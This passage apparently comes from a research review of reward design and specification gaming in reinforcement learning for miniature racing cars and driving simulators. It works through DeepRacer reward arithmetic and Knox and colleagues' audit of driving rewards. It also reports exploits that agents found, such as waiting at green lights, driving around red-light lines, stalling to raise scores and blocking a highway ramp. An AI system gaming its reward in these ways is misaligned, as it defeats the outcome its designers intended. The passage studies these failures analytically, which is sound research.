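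A policy can overfit to the simulator by relying on details that a real track lacks. To decide when to stop training, Balaji and colleagues saved the policy at intervals and put each saved version through what they call robust evaluation. They ran it ten times in the simulator, adding random noise to its actions, starting it from several points and driving it in both directions. To check this method, they drove six versions from each training condition, for six trials each, around a copy of the simulated track printed on carpet. The versions that did consistently well in robust evaluation also did well on the carpet. Robust evaluation measures progress around the track and ignores the reward, so it would expose an agent that collected reward without getting around the track, but not one that drove slowly.

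A further experiment compared training methods by testing the resulting policies under five real-world conditions: two speeds, bright sunlight, no barriers to hide the surroundings, and a track made of duct tape in an office corridor. Each policy had six trials per condition.

| Training in the simulator | Successful trials out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, top speed 1 m/s | 12 to 16, depending on the track |
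| Top speed 0.33 m/s | 4 |
| Top speed 2.33 m/s | 24 |
| Random changes to image colours | 26 |
| Best combination of methods | 27 |

The policy trained at 2.33 m/s had reached only 57.9 percent progress in the simulator. It probably did better on the real tracks because the cars there drove at 1 m/s or less. The best policy also completed laps of the carpet track in 11 seconds, at about 1.6 m/s.

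Lap times on a physical track are hard to interpret because the user sets the car's maximum throttle by hand. *DeepRacer on Physical Track* (2024), for example, set it to 28 percent. *A Short Ride on AWS DeepRacer 2020* (Chung, 2020) reports a policy that took about 15 seconds per lap in the simulator but could finish a physical lap within 9 seconds. A researcher who wants lap time as the true reward should therefore measure it in the simulator, where the policy alone determines the speed.

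### What a car earns under AWS's example rewards

AWS publishes example reward functions for users to adapt. The main ones give the following rewards at each step, with almost nothing for leaving the track:

| Purpose | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Follow the centre line | 1 in the middle fifth of the track, 0.5 or 0.1 further out |
| Stay inside the borders | 1 if all wheels are on the track and the car's centre is at least 5 cm from the border |
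| Prevent zig-zag | As for the centre line, but multiplied by 0.8 if the wheels turn more than 15 degrees |
| Avoid objects | Up to 1 for staying inside the borders and up to 4 for keeping clear of objects in the same lane |
| Drive fast | 1 at 1 m/s or more, 0.5 below that |
| Keep to a schedule | 1, plus 10 at every hundredth step if the car is on course to finish within 300 steps |

The first four contain no term for time, so they have the same flaw as the toy-car reward that gives one point per step. At 15 steps per second, a car that stays inside the borders for a 20-second lap earns 300 points, and one that finishes in 10 seconds earns 150. Completing the lap ends the episode, so the faster car cannot make up the difference on a second lap. AWS's page on the reality gap gives a rate of ten actions per second, at which the returns would be 200 and 100.

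Discounting reduces the difference, because it lowers the value of the extra steps at the end of the slow lap.

| Discount factor γ | 20-second lap | 10-second lap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 300 | 150 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

With γ = 0.9, neither speed has an advantage at the start of the lap. Slow driving regains its advantage only near the finish line. At a point where a fast car has 10 steps left and a slow car has 20, the fast car's remaining return is 6.5 and the slow car's is 8.8.

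The two examples that mention speed or time also do not reliably favour a fast lap. Suppose a car drives at a steady speed around the 17.67-metre track in Chung's logs and earns the "drive fast" reward.

| Speed | Steps per lap | Return without discounting | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 m/s | 803 | 402 | 50 |
| 1 m/s | 265 | 265 | 93 |
| 2 m/s | 133 | 133 | 74 |

Without discounting, a crawling car earns the most reward, even though it gets only half a point per step. With γ = 0.99, the best of the three speeds is 1 m/s, which is exactly the threshold, and a car driving twice as fast earns less.

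The schedule has a similar flaw, because slower laps can earn more points. A lap of 150 steps earns 160 points, with only one bonus because the car finishes before the second. A lap of 299 steps earns 319 points, including two bonuses, and a lap of 600 steps earns 600 points without any bonus.

A user might try to solve the problem by making the reward equal to the car's speed. One answer in the AWS forum thread *how to increase the speed of a deep racer car* warns, without showing the mathematics, that rewarding speed makes the car go slower, whether speed is the whole reward or is combined with another. The warning is right about many combinations. For example, if a car earns 1 point plus its speed at each step, it gets 1,068 points for a lap at 0.33 m/s but only 398 for a lap at 2 m/s.

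The warning is too broad when the reward is speed alone. Speed added up over time is distance, so without discounting, a lap along the middle line earns 265 points at any speed. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a lap earns 147 points at 2 m/s and only 93 at 1 m/s, so the reward favors driving faster. But a car can also earn more by driving further, which is a weakness of this reward. Without discounting, weaving that lengthens the path by 10 percent earns 10 percent more reward. Chung points out that a car with enough room could circle forever and never complete the lap.

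In *MicroRacer*, a simple racing simulator for students, Asperti and Del Brutto (2022) made speed the only positive reward. Leaving the track or driving too slowly brings a penalty and ends the episode, and they discount future rewards with γ = 0.99. They object to DeepRacer because its users could change little except the reward, which they call "a bad and easily biased way of teaching a behaviour".

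AWS also describes a much simpler reward: 1 point for reaching the finish, −1 for leaving the track and 0 otherwise. It recommends this only "if time or speed is not an issue", but discounting makes the reward favour speed. At γ = 0.99, the point at the finish is worth 0.22 at the start of a 10-second lap and 0.05 at the start of a 20-second lap. The harder problem is that an untrained car would almost never reach the finish, as with the simulated bicycle and its distant goal.

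### Do the cars really drive slowly?

Two reported results are consistent with the arithmetic. Chung trained a car on AWS's default centre-line reward with speeds of up to 1 m/s, and its laps averaged 36 seconds. If this was the 17.67-metre track, the car averaged 0.49 m/s, about half its top speed. Balaji and colleagues also rewarded closeness to the centre line and allowed up to 1 m/s in their first tests. Their cars took about 35 seconds per lap in the simulator, while a lap of the real copy of the track took 18 to 22 seconds at 0.8 to 1 m/s.

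This is weak evidence that the cars were prolonging their laps to collect more reward. Chung used γ = 0.9, which almost removes that incentive until the last few seconds. Slow driving reduces the risk of leaving the track, which would end all later rewards. The cars also need time to accelerate and may not drive straight.

Training conditions can also slow a car down. In *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Miniature Autonomous Car Racing*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2020) trained DeepRacer policies on one simulated track and tested them on another of the same shape but with different lighting, textures and background. The completion rate fell by at least 40 percentage points. Randomly altering the camera images during training raised the completion rate on the test track, but the cars drove more cautiously and took longer.

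Chu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by separating the two tasks. They first trained a "teacher" on unaltered images, so that it learned a fast line. They then trained a "student" network, without using the reward, to look at altered images and choose the action that the teacher had chosen for the originals. The best student completed 52 percent of its 50 test laps, compared with 18.4 percent for its teacher, and was 0.23 seconds faster per lap. So a slow lap can result from uncertainty about what the camera shows, even when the reward is sound.

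In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Racing and Object Avoidance on AWS DeepRacer*, McCalip, Pradhan and Yang compared AWS's object-avoidance reward with two they designed, on a track with three stationary cars. One guided the car along a path computed in advance by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. The other pointed it towards the furthest spot it could see. The trained cars could choose any speed from 1 to 1.5 m/s, which excludes policies that crawl.

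| Reward | Best mean lap time | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AWS object avoidance | 14.27 s | 3 hours |
| Path computed by A* | 11.98 s | 1.5 hours |
| Furthest visible point | 13.08 s | 0.5 hours |

Training with AWS's reward produced laps more than two seconds slower than training with the A* reward. But the A* reward also contained information about a good route, so the difference may not be due only to the lack of a time term in AWS's reward.

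### Weaving, spinning and cut corners

Weaving is the best-known fault of DeepRacer cars. According to HKU SPACE's *AWS DeepRacer* (2025), a repost of an article by the competitor Lars Lorentz Ludvigsen, most models struggle to drive straight and instead swing left and right on the straights. This lengthens the path, and the car may enter the next bend at an angle it cannot handle.

The centre-line reward does not penalise weaving because it gives 1 point anywhere in the middle fifth of the track. A car that weaves within this band earns as much per step as one that drives straight, and more per lap if the longer path takes more steps. To discourage weaving, AWS multiplies the reward by 0.8 when the steering angle exceeds 15 degrees.

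A weaving car that exceeds the 15-degree steering threshold on half its steps averages 0.9 points per step. Without discounting, weaving still earns more if it makes the lap over 11 percent longer. With γ = 0.9, the length of the lap hardly matters, so the penalty works as intended. But it doesn't discourage weaving below 15 degrees, and it also lowers the reward in sharp bends, where the car has to steer hard.

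The reward is only one possible cause of zig-zagging. AWS warns that too wide a range of steering angles also causes it. Chung's first car could steer only 30 degrees left, 30 degrees right or straight ahead, so it had to alternate between these to follow a gentle curve. A later version with seven steering angles was much more stable on a physical track. HKU SPACE also lists differences between the simulator and the real car as a possible cause. A researcher could separate these causes by giving different rewards to cars with the same set of actions.

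Chung also saw a car start to spin endlessly under a reward based on how well it steered towards a point further along the track. The spinning appeared after several rounds of training with high speeds and a low discount factor. Chung describes it as a local optimum, a policy that small changes do not improve. Steady driving should have earned more than spinning, so this looks like a failure to learn the best policy, whereas the boat in CoastRunners had found a policy that scored more than the intended behaviour.

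Bonuses can fail because they have almost no effect on what the agent learns. In the thread *updated reward function to speed up but not working as expected*, a user had added 10 points every 50 steps for good progress, but the car became slower. One person replied that the condition was so easy to meet that the car probably received the bonus however it drove, and that an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 looks only about 10 steps ahead. At that discount factor, a 10-point bonus 50 steps away is worth 0.05 points now.

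*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) gives the clearest account of corner cutting. It describes an agent that drives in a racing game and is rewarded for progress measured along the middle of the track. The agent can gain progress quickly by driving across the inside of a bend, so the designers added a penalty, which grows with speed, for time spent with at least three tyres outside the track. A similar penalty for touching walls stops the agent from using them to change direction quickly. In the 2019 version of DeepRacer, a car could also have cut corners with two wheels outside the border, because the episode continued until the car was more than half a track width from the middle line.

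In *Unraveling Reward Functions for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing in AWS DeepRacer*, Tian, Guerra John and Yang (2023) trained one car for an hour on each of three rewards, then had each car drive ten laps among three slower moving cars. The centre-line reward omits part of the task because it ignores other cars, and the car trained on it crashed 1.5 times more per lap than the car trained on AWS's object-avoidance reward. But it left the track less often, 0.5 times per lap compared with 0.8.

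The weights in the object-avoidance reward may explain that difference. A car that keeps clear of other cars but has a wheel outside the border still earns about 4 of the 5 available points.

The third reward gave extra points for approaching another car while staying out of its lane, and more points the closer the agent came. This was meant to encourage overtaking, but an agent could get more points by driving alongside the other car for as long as possible. The trained car had the fastest laps of the three, so it did little of this. An hour of training may have been too short for the agent to find the exploit, or the exploit may have been too risky to increase its total reward.

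### RoboRacer and the comparison of six rewards

RoboRacer, known until recently as F1TENTH, is a larger and faster car for university research and competitions. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) describes it as typically a 1/10-scale vehicle with cameras, motion sensors and a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby objects. Researchers can change its hardware and software and choose among several simulators.

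In *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) compared rewards on a simulated car of this kind. A conventional program steered it along a path calculated in advance, and a neural network adjusted the steering to avoid obstacles. Because the network could not set the speed directly, the car could lose time only by taking a longer path or sharper turns.

Every agent received 1 point for completing a lap and −1 for crashing. One agent received nothing else. The others also received one of three rewards at each step:

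- Distance: 0.5 × the fraction of the track covered in that step.
- Heading: 0.04 × V cos θ − 0.004 × d, where V is the speed, θ the angle between the car's direction and a reference line, and d the distance from that line.
- Minimum steering: −0.01 × |δ|, where δ is the steering angle.

Evans and colleagues scaled V, d and δ by their maximum values or the track width. They tried the distance and heading rewards with both the middle of the track and the path with the least curvature as the reference line. The path with the least curvature usually allows faster laps. All agents used the same algorithm (TD3) and trained for 100,000 steps. Each then drove 1,000 test laps with randomly placed obstacles.

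| Reward | Mean lap time | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Finish and crash only | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Distance, middle line | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Distance, low-curvature line | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Heading, middle line | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Heading, low-curvature line | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Minimum steering | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

All five additional rewards made the car faster, and four of them also made it crash more often. The heading reward with the low-curvature line produced the fastest laps and the most crashes. Which agent is best therefore depends on how much lap time one would give up to avoid a crash.

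The first part of the heading reward, V cos θ, measures almost the same thing as the distance reward on a different scale. It is the car's speed along the line, and multiplying it by the duration of a step gives the distance covered in that step. Evans and colleagues suggest that the heading reward performed better because it includes velocity as well as position, but the scale, the penalty for leaving the line or chance differences between training runs could also explain the result.

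Of the rewards compared, the minimum-steering reward came closest to producing specification gaming. Its designers reasoned that the path with the least steering is usually close to the fastest one. The trained car stayed in the middle of the track, took a long path through the corners and made wide detours around obstacles. Evans and colleagues write that it appears to have minimized the steering at each step. The stated objective was little steering and the intended outcome was a fast lap, so the behaviour counts as specification gaming if the car did steer little. The paper does not report the car's total steering, and poor learning could have produced similar detours.

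The minimum-steering agent was still faster than the agent trained only to finish. If that simpler agent were the base policy and lap time the true reward, the minimum-steering agent would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But on an empty track it took 9.8 seconds, while the conventional program alone took 7.2, so it could count as reward hacking if the program were the base policy.

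### Drifting as a wanted surprise

An agent can also find an unplanned behaviour that serves the designers' purpose. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) trained a simulated F1TENTH car with a reward for progress along the middle of the track and a penalty for leaving it. They did not prescribe a racing line or driving style. The car learned to drift, sliding sideways through bends while using throttle and steering to control the slide. Drifting is the fastest way round a bend on a slippery surface.

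Ilie and colleagues report that Czechmanowski and colleagues had already seen drifting emerge from such a reward on a 1/8-scale car, and that the car outperformed expert human drivers. Drifting was therefore no surprise by 2026, though the agent still found it through its own search. The new study used a track adapted from the earlier work.

The reward encourages speed partly because of how episodes end. A car earns the same total progress reward for one lap at any speed, so if the episode ended at the finish line and rewards were not discounted, driving faster would earn nothing extra. Ilie and colleagues instead let the car continue for up to 4,096 steps of 0.01 seconds, or about 41 seconds, so a faster car covers more ground and earns more. The algorithm also estimates the rewards that would have followed the cut-off, so the time limit does not distort what the car learns.

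Circling does not help either, because the car loses the progress it just made when it turns back. The subtraction works as in potential-based shaping, except that each completed lap adds to the total reward.

More detailed rewards could have prevented drifting. A centre-line reward discourages the car from using the full width of the track, and a penalty for large steering angles can discourage the counter-steering that controls a slide. Each restriction added to stop weaving or corner cutting may also rule out a good technique that nobody thought of.

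Ilie and colleagues wanted their car to drift so that it would learn to recover from skids. They continued training the racing policy with a new reward for regaining control quickly. They then tested recovery, which lap time alone would not show, by starting the simulated car in 294 out-of-control states. The policy recovered from 109 of them, and a conventional steering program recovered from 38. It also did better than a policy trained from scratch to recover. In trials on a physical F1TENTH car started from one difficult state, the policy recovered half the time and the conventional program never did.

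### Tuning rewards or measuring exploits

Most researchers who use model racing cars look for a reward that produces good driving, not for exploits. Evans and colleagues come closest to measuring specification gaming. They changed the reward while keeping the algorithm and training time fixed, and judged the agents on lap time and completion. But they don't report final returns to compare with these results, and they tuned each reward's weights by hand to achieve high completion rates. Their 1,000 laps measure how reliably a trained agent drives, not how much agents trained on the same reward differ.

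McCalip and colleagues also judged their cars by lap time, but first selected the version of each policy with the highest reward. If the reward favours slow laps, this method may select a slow version even when training has produced a faster one. Selecting by lap time would hide this flaw in the reward, so a study of specification gaming would report results from both selection methods.

AWS advises users to start with a simple reward and refine it step by step, and it lets them compare their cars' performance on a leaderboard. Jackie Moffett writes on AWS's blog that over 560,000 people took part in the DeepRacer League in six years. They must have tried many faulty rewards, but competitors have little reason to publish the ones that failed. Notes such as Chung's and a few forum threads record only a small and probably unrepresentative share of them.

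Published research has the same gap. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found no blatant loopholes in published rewards for autonomous driving, and suggests that designers had probably found and fixed them through trial and error before publication. The reward formula in *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) has seven weighted terms, including a penalty for a car that stays below 0.05 m/s for some time. The designers evidently expected cars to stall or had seen it happen, but the formula doesn't show how often they did.

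DeepRacer would suit a direct test of the border reward. A researcher could train several cars at each of several discount factors, let them choose between slow and fast speeds, and record return and lap time. If the cars exploit the reward's lack of a time term, their laps should become slower as the discount factor approaches 1. If they drive slowly only to stay on the track, widening the track should make them faster at every discount factor.

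## Reward functions in full-size driving simulators

A car on public roads has to obey signals and share the road with other drivers, so its reward usually needs more terms than a racing car's. Researchers train such cars in simulators of ordinary traffic. The best known, CARLA, models photorealistic towns but runs slowly. Newer simulators such as Waymax and PufferDrive leave out camera images and represent the world as objects such as vehicles and lanes. This makes them fast enough for very large-scale training (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026).

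The main audit of reward functions for driving is *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which W. Bradley Knox and colleagues released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to their authors for missing details.

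Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring results |
| Preference orderings | The reward ranks two drives differently from people |
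| Indifference points | Driving earns more than parking even at a crash risk people would refuse |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a way that earns reward |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits a result that matters, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result, such as collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent drives well |
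| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the rule for ending an episode |

Thirteen of the 19 publications used reward shaping, such as rewarding cars for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, or penalizing them for changing lanes or leaving the lane centre. Each of these habits is usually sensible but has obvious exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

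Eight of these 13 publications were among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely. None of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Only three reported their trained agents' returns, so readers of the other five cannot easily tell whether a car drove badly because it had learned poorly or because bad driving earned more reward.

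### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To check preference orderings, Knox and colleagues compared two cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. They presume that any stakeholder would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision.

They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, since collisions appeared impossible in the tenth reward's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than parking. The table shows two rewards that failed the test and the two that passed.

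| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway driving (2019) | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

For the crash in the crowd, the audit prints −515.71, but its own formula gives −2,342, and its later results agree with that figure.

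The CARLA reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts up to 2 points each for driving on the pavement and in the wrong lane, but at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, which is equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

The test shows that this reward gives a car no incentive to stay parked, even if driving is certain to end in a crash. It does not predict that a car trained on the reward will crash on purpose, because a crash ends the episode and forfeits the other 500 points.

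The returns depend on assumptions about speed and route length, which Knox and colleagues state for each reward. They calculated the returns without discounting, although nearly all the designers used it in training. Discounting would not make the seven failed rewards pass, because it would shrink the penalty for the crash more than the reward for the progress before it.

### How much crash risk is acceptable?

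A reward that passes this test may still favour very dangerous driving. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash risk at which driving and parking have the same expected return. Let p be the probability that a drive succeeds, and assume that every other drive ends in a crash halfway. The two choices are equal when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return.

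Suppose that parking earns 0, a successful drive earns 100 and a halfway crash earns −50. Then 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p = 1/3, or one successful drive for every two crashes. The successful drive covers one full route and the two crashes cover half a route each. That makes two crashes in two route lengths, or one crash per route length. The general formula in the audit is

route lengths per crash = p/(1 − p) + 1/2.

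On a 1 km route, a car earns more reward by driving than by parking if it averages more than 1 km between crashes.

The two rewards that passed the parking test had break-even distances of 0.11 km for the intersection and 1.02 km for the crowd. The other seven had no break-even distance, because driving earned more than parking even when a crash was certain.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with an estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which they made by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. The estimate is roughly 2,000 km between crashes, about 2,000 times the distance for the crowd reward. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as these drunk teenagers would earn more by driving than by parking.

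The comparison is rough because it compares police-reported crashes on all kinds of roads with any collision in a simulator, sometimes on a route of only 20 metres. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which, according to the audit, should not have to meet real-world safety standards. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from moving?

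Correcting the problem through the crash penalty alone would require a very large penalty. In the 1 km route example, a crash halfway along the route would have to give a return of about −200,000 to move the break-even point to 2,000 km. One objection is that a car trained with such a penalty would learn not to drive at all.

An untrained car might complete one drive in ten. If each crash returns −200,000, its expected return from driving is about −180,000, compared with 0 for parking. Parking is therefore the better choice at this stage, but the car can't improve without the experience it would get from driving.

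Some evidence supports this worry. *DriveMind* (2025) compared several rewards, one of which gave −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and cars trained on it with PPO drove at almost zero speed. But that reward gave nothing for progress, so parking would have been an optimal policy with a penalty of any size. A richer reward with large safety penalties produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving, which is closer to the predicted behavior.

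Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use a low crash penalty as temporary shaping. The more skilled the car, the larger the penalty can be before driving stops being worthwhile. If a completed drive returns 100 and a halfway crash returns −10, a car that completes one drive in ten still gains from driving, because 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. A car that completes 99 drives in 100 gains even if a crash returns −9,000. The designer could therefore start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, without changing the true reward.

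Knox and colleagues leave testing this idea to future work. They also suggest choosing the true penalty by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths, and in 2020 it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

### What trial and error can hide

All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error, training an agent, adjusting the reward and repeating this until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues think this probably explains why they found no blatant loopholes. In their one example, which was mild, a car in a racing game earned reward for staying near the middle of the track, so it did not take the fastest line.

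Tuning the reward would catch a car that drives in circles, but it can leave less obvious faults in place. The designer tunes the reward with one algorithm and a certain amount of training, so its effects in other conditions remain unknown. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer after settling on a reward. Longer training could lead to new exploits, since Pan and colleagues found that behaviour can change suddenly as optimization power grows. Tuning also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm the designer tuned it with.

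Knox and colleagues suggest a more careful way to look for subtle loopholes. The designer takes a drive that contains some undesirable behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns of the two drives. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* accepts trial and error in reward design when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when an agent's behaviour reveals that the reward measures the wrong outcome. Publications seldom describe the design process, so readers usually cannot tell what a designer did. Only one of the ten papers reviewed stated its reward, discount factor, time step and ending rule in full, and these omissions also make the work harder to replicate.

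### Are the rewards of 2025 and 2026 better?

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) cites the audit and avoids most shaping. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point, while lesser faults such as speeding reduce the points the car earns at that moment. A car that crashes halfway therefore earns about 49 points, more than the 0 a parked car earns, so the reward fails the parking test. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that, early in training, it would not punish the car for starting to drive.

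Two other recent rewards pass the parking test. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated road users in GPUDrive, another fast simulator. Each road user earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Sisask and colleagues gave 0.25 points for each of up to eight waypoints and subtracted a crash penalty that rises with speed. They varied the size of the penalty at random to produce both careful and reckless drivers.

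The table applies the audit's tests to all three. For Cornelisse and colleagues, it assumes that the car stops after the crash. For Sisask and colleagues, it assumes the highest penalty, eight waypoints and a crash at 10 m/s, and ignores small terms such as lane position.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive | Break-even route lengths per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 49 | 0 | 100 | None |
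| Cornelisse and colleagues | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Sisask and colleagues | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

By this measure, the newer rewards are hardly stricter than the ones in the audit. In GPUDrive, an agent could also keep driving after a collision. If it hit another car once and still reached its goal, it would earn 0.25 points, more than it would for staying parked.

The trained agents drove much more safely than these figures might suggest. In 10,000 new traffic scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues' agents reached their goals 99.8 percent of the time and collided 0.44 percent of the time. Jaeger and colleagues' car scored 0.36 for collisions with vehicles, compared with 2.42 for Roach, an earlier CARLA agent with a more complicated reward. A lenient reward can therefore produce fairly careful driving if finishing the route earns much more than crashing. But each GPUDrive scene lasts only nine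 seconds, so the agents there still collided about once per half hour of driving.

*CaRL*'s reward also has a weakness that Knox and colleagues had pointed out in rewards for progress. A taxi that always stops halfway earns the same reward for progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) treats crashes more strictly. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches, and a collision replaces the score for that stretch with −5. Progress in that stretch therefore cannot offset the penalty, although progress from earlier stretches still could.

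Reward shaping remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists rewards for heading, smooth steering, and a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car could also earn that bonus unless the bonus requires movement. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) still rewards cars for pointing along the lane, but it gives the range of values for each reward term in a table, which is better reporting than the audit usually found.

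### Exploits in recent driving studies

When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach on its original reward, the car sometimes learned to exploit the reward by waiting at green lights. Roach's reward compares the car's speed with a target speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car stopped there earns the full speed reward. Because CARLA's lights are red for much longer than they are green, a car that also waits through the green phase loses little reward, and it runs no risk of a collision.

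In many training runs, the cars eventually stopped this behaviour, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably to catch the next red. One car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before the light and accelerated to 5 m/s after it.

With larger batches of data per update, cars trained on Roach's reward stopped driving altogether on many routes. They still earned reward for good position and heading, but their average score on the CARLA benchmark fell from 34 to 2. A car can therefore learn to stay still from shaping as well as from a heavy crash penalty.

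Whether a car can exploit such a reward also depends on how the episode begins. Jaeger and colleagues tried adding separate rewards for speed, comfort and distance from danger to their design. In early experiments in CARLA, this made the driving worse because a stationary car does well on all three. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, the car starts at the human driver's speed, so it cannot avoid driving. The same change there raised the benchmark score from 91.3 to 93.9 in traffic that replays the recordings.

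Sisask and colleagues found a different exploit at traffic lights. They trained cars in PufferDrive on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where a line across the lane entering the intersection represents a red light. A car loses points if it crosses the line. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and ran the light without a penalty.

Sisask and colleagues found the exploit when they tested the cars in CARLA, which has its own rules for traffic lights, and inspected 110 violations by hand. They attribute about 16 percent of the violations to this exploit. Most of the rest occurred because the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which counts as a violation in CARLA but not in the training simulator. They suggest an extra penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red. They cannot explain why an earlier system, Gigaflow, rarely ran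 red lights even though its reward was, as far as they know, very similar.

The same cars often ignored stop signs, and the reward had no term for them. The map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so Sisask and colleagues chose not to penalize crossing either kind of sign. This is a deliberate case of the missing attribute described in the audit. In 62 percent of the 117 violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to react to. In 14 percent, the violation created a dangerous situation.

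Unequal penalties can create another loophole. In trials for *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), a collision carried a larger penalty than a lesser violation, and the car drove off the road to take the smaller penalty instead of learning to avoid collisions. The designers then gave all such events the same penalty. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets a larger penalty for leaving the road (−15) than for hitting another vehicle (−10). If a car could avoid another vehicle only by leaving the road, these penalties would favour the collision.

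Some designers now look for loopholes before they train. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a benchmark that compares a planned path with up to three paths rated by people. The benchmark checks the plan only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a car could stray between those times. It also counts only the best match. For training, the designers added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds and combined the rated paths with fixed weights. They kept the standard score for evaluation.

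### Simulated traffic that scored well by stalling

An agent can also exploit a score without being trained by reinforcement learning. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a model that generates simulated road users for testing self-driving cars. The model learns from recorded traffic, and an engineer can request vehicles with higher scores for safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration. The speed score's name is misleading, because slower vehicles score higher. Lu and colleagues wanted vehicles to respond to the request but still move at realistic speeds.

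Requesting a higher speed score greatly affected an early version of the model. To check whether the resulting traffic was plausible, Lu and colleagues measured how many vehicles stalled, how many left the road, and how their speeds compared with the recordings. They counted a vehicle as stalled if it moved less than 10 cm in a tenth of a second.

| Version | Gain in speed score | Vehicles stalled | Speed compared with recordings | Vehicles off the road |
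|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (40,000 training steps) | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% | 34.6% |
| Later, old labelling rule (200,000 steps) | 9.5 | 65.4% | 94% | 32.9% |
| Final, new labelling rule (200,000 steps) | 8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% | 32.5% |

The early version's score made it look six times as responsive as the final one, but it earned that score largely by stopping vehicles.

Comparing speeds with the recordings exposed the problem most clearly. The share of stalled vehicles is harder to interpret because it was also high in the final version. In that version, about 63 percent of vehicles were stalled without the request for a higher speed score, presumably because many were parked or queuing, and the request added only 2.1 percentage points. The share of vehicles off the road hardly differed between versions.

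Lu and colleagues say their new labelling rule addresses two failures, one of which is stalling. The old rule gave safety labels only to vehicles close to a hazard, whereas the new rule labels all vehicles and gives distant hazards less weight. But the later version that still used the old rule kept 94 percent of the recorded speed, so the new rule was not needed to stop the stalling. Longer training or one of the other changes to the model is a more likely explanation.

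## The highway merge experiment

Pan and colleagues made the most systematic use of a driving simulator to study specification gaming. They wrote faulty rewards on purpose, whereas most of the driving studies described so far came across an exploit while trying to produce good driving.

The paper's best-known result concerns cars joining a highway from a ramp. The reward was the mean speed of all traffic, although the designers wanted short commutes. Small neural networks learned to merge, while large ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, blocking everyone behind it.

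### The simulated road

SUMO, the simulator that Flow runs on, moves each vehicle individually along a road map. The researcher chooses the roads, how often vehicles enter, and which vehicles the agent controls.

All other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving. It sets a driver's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

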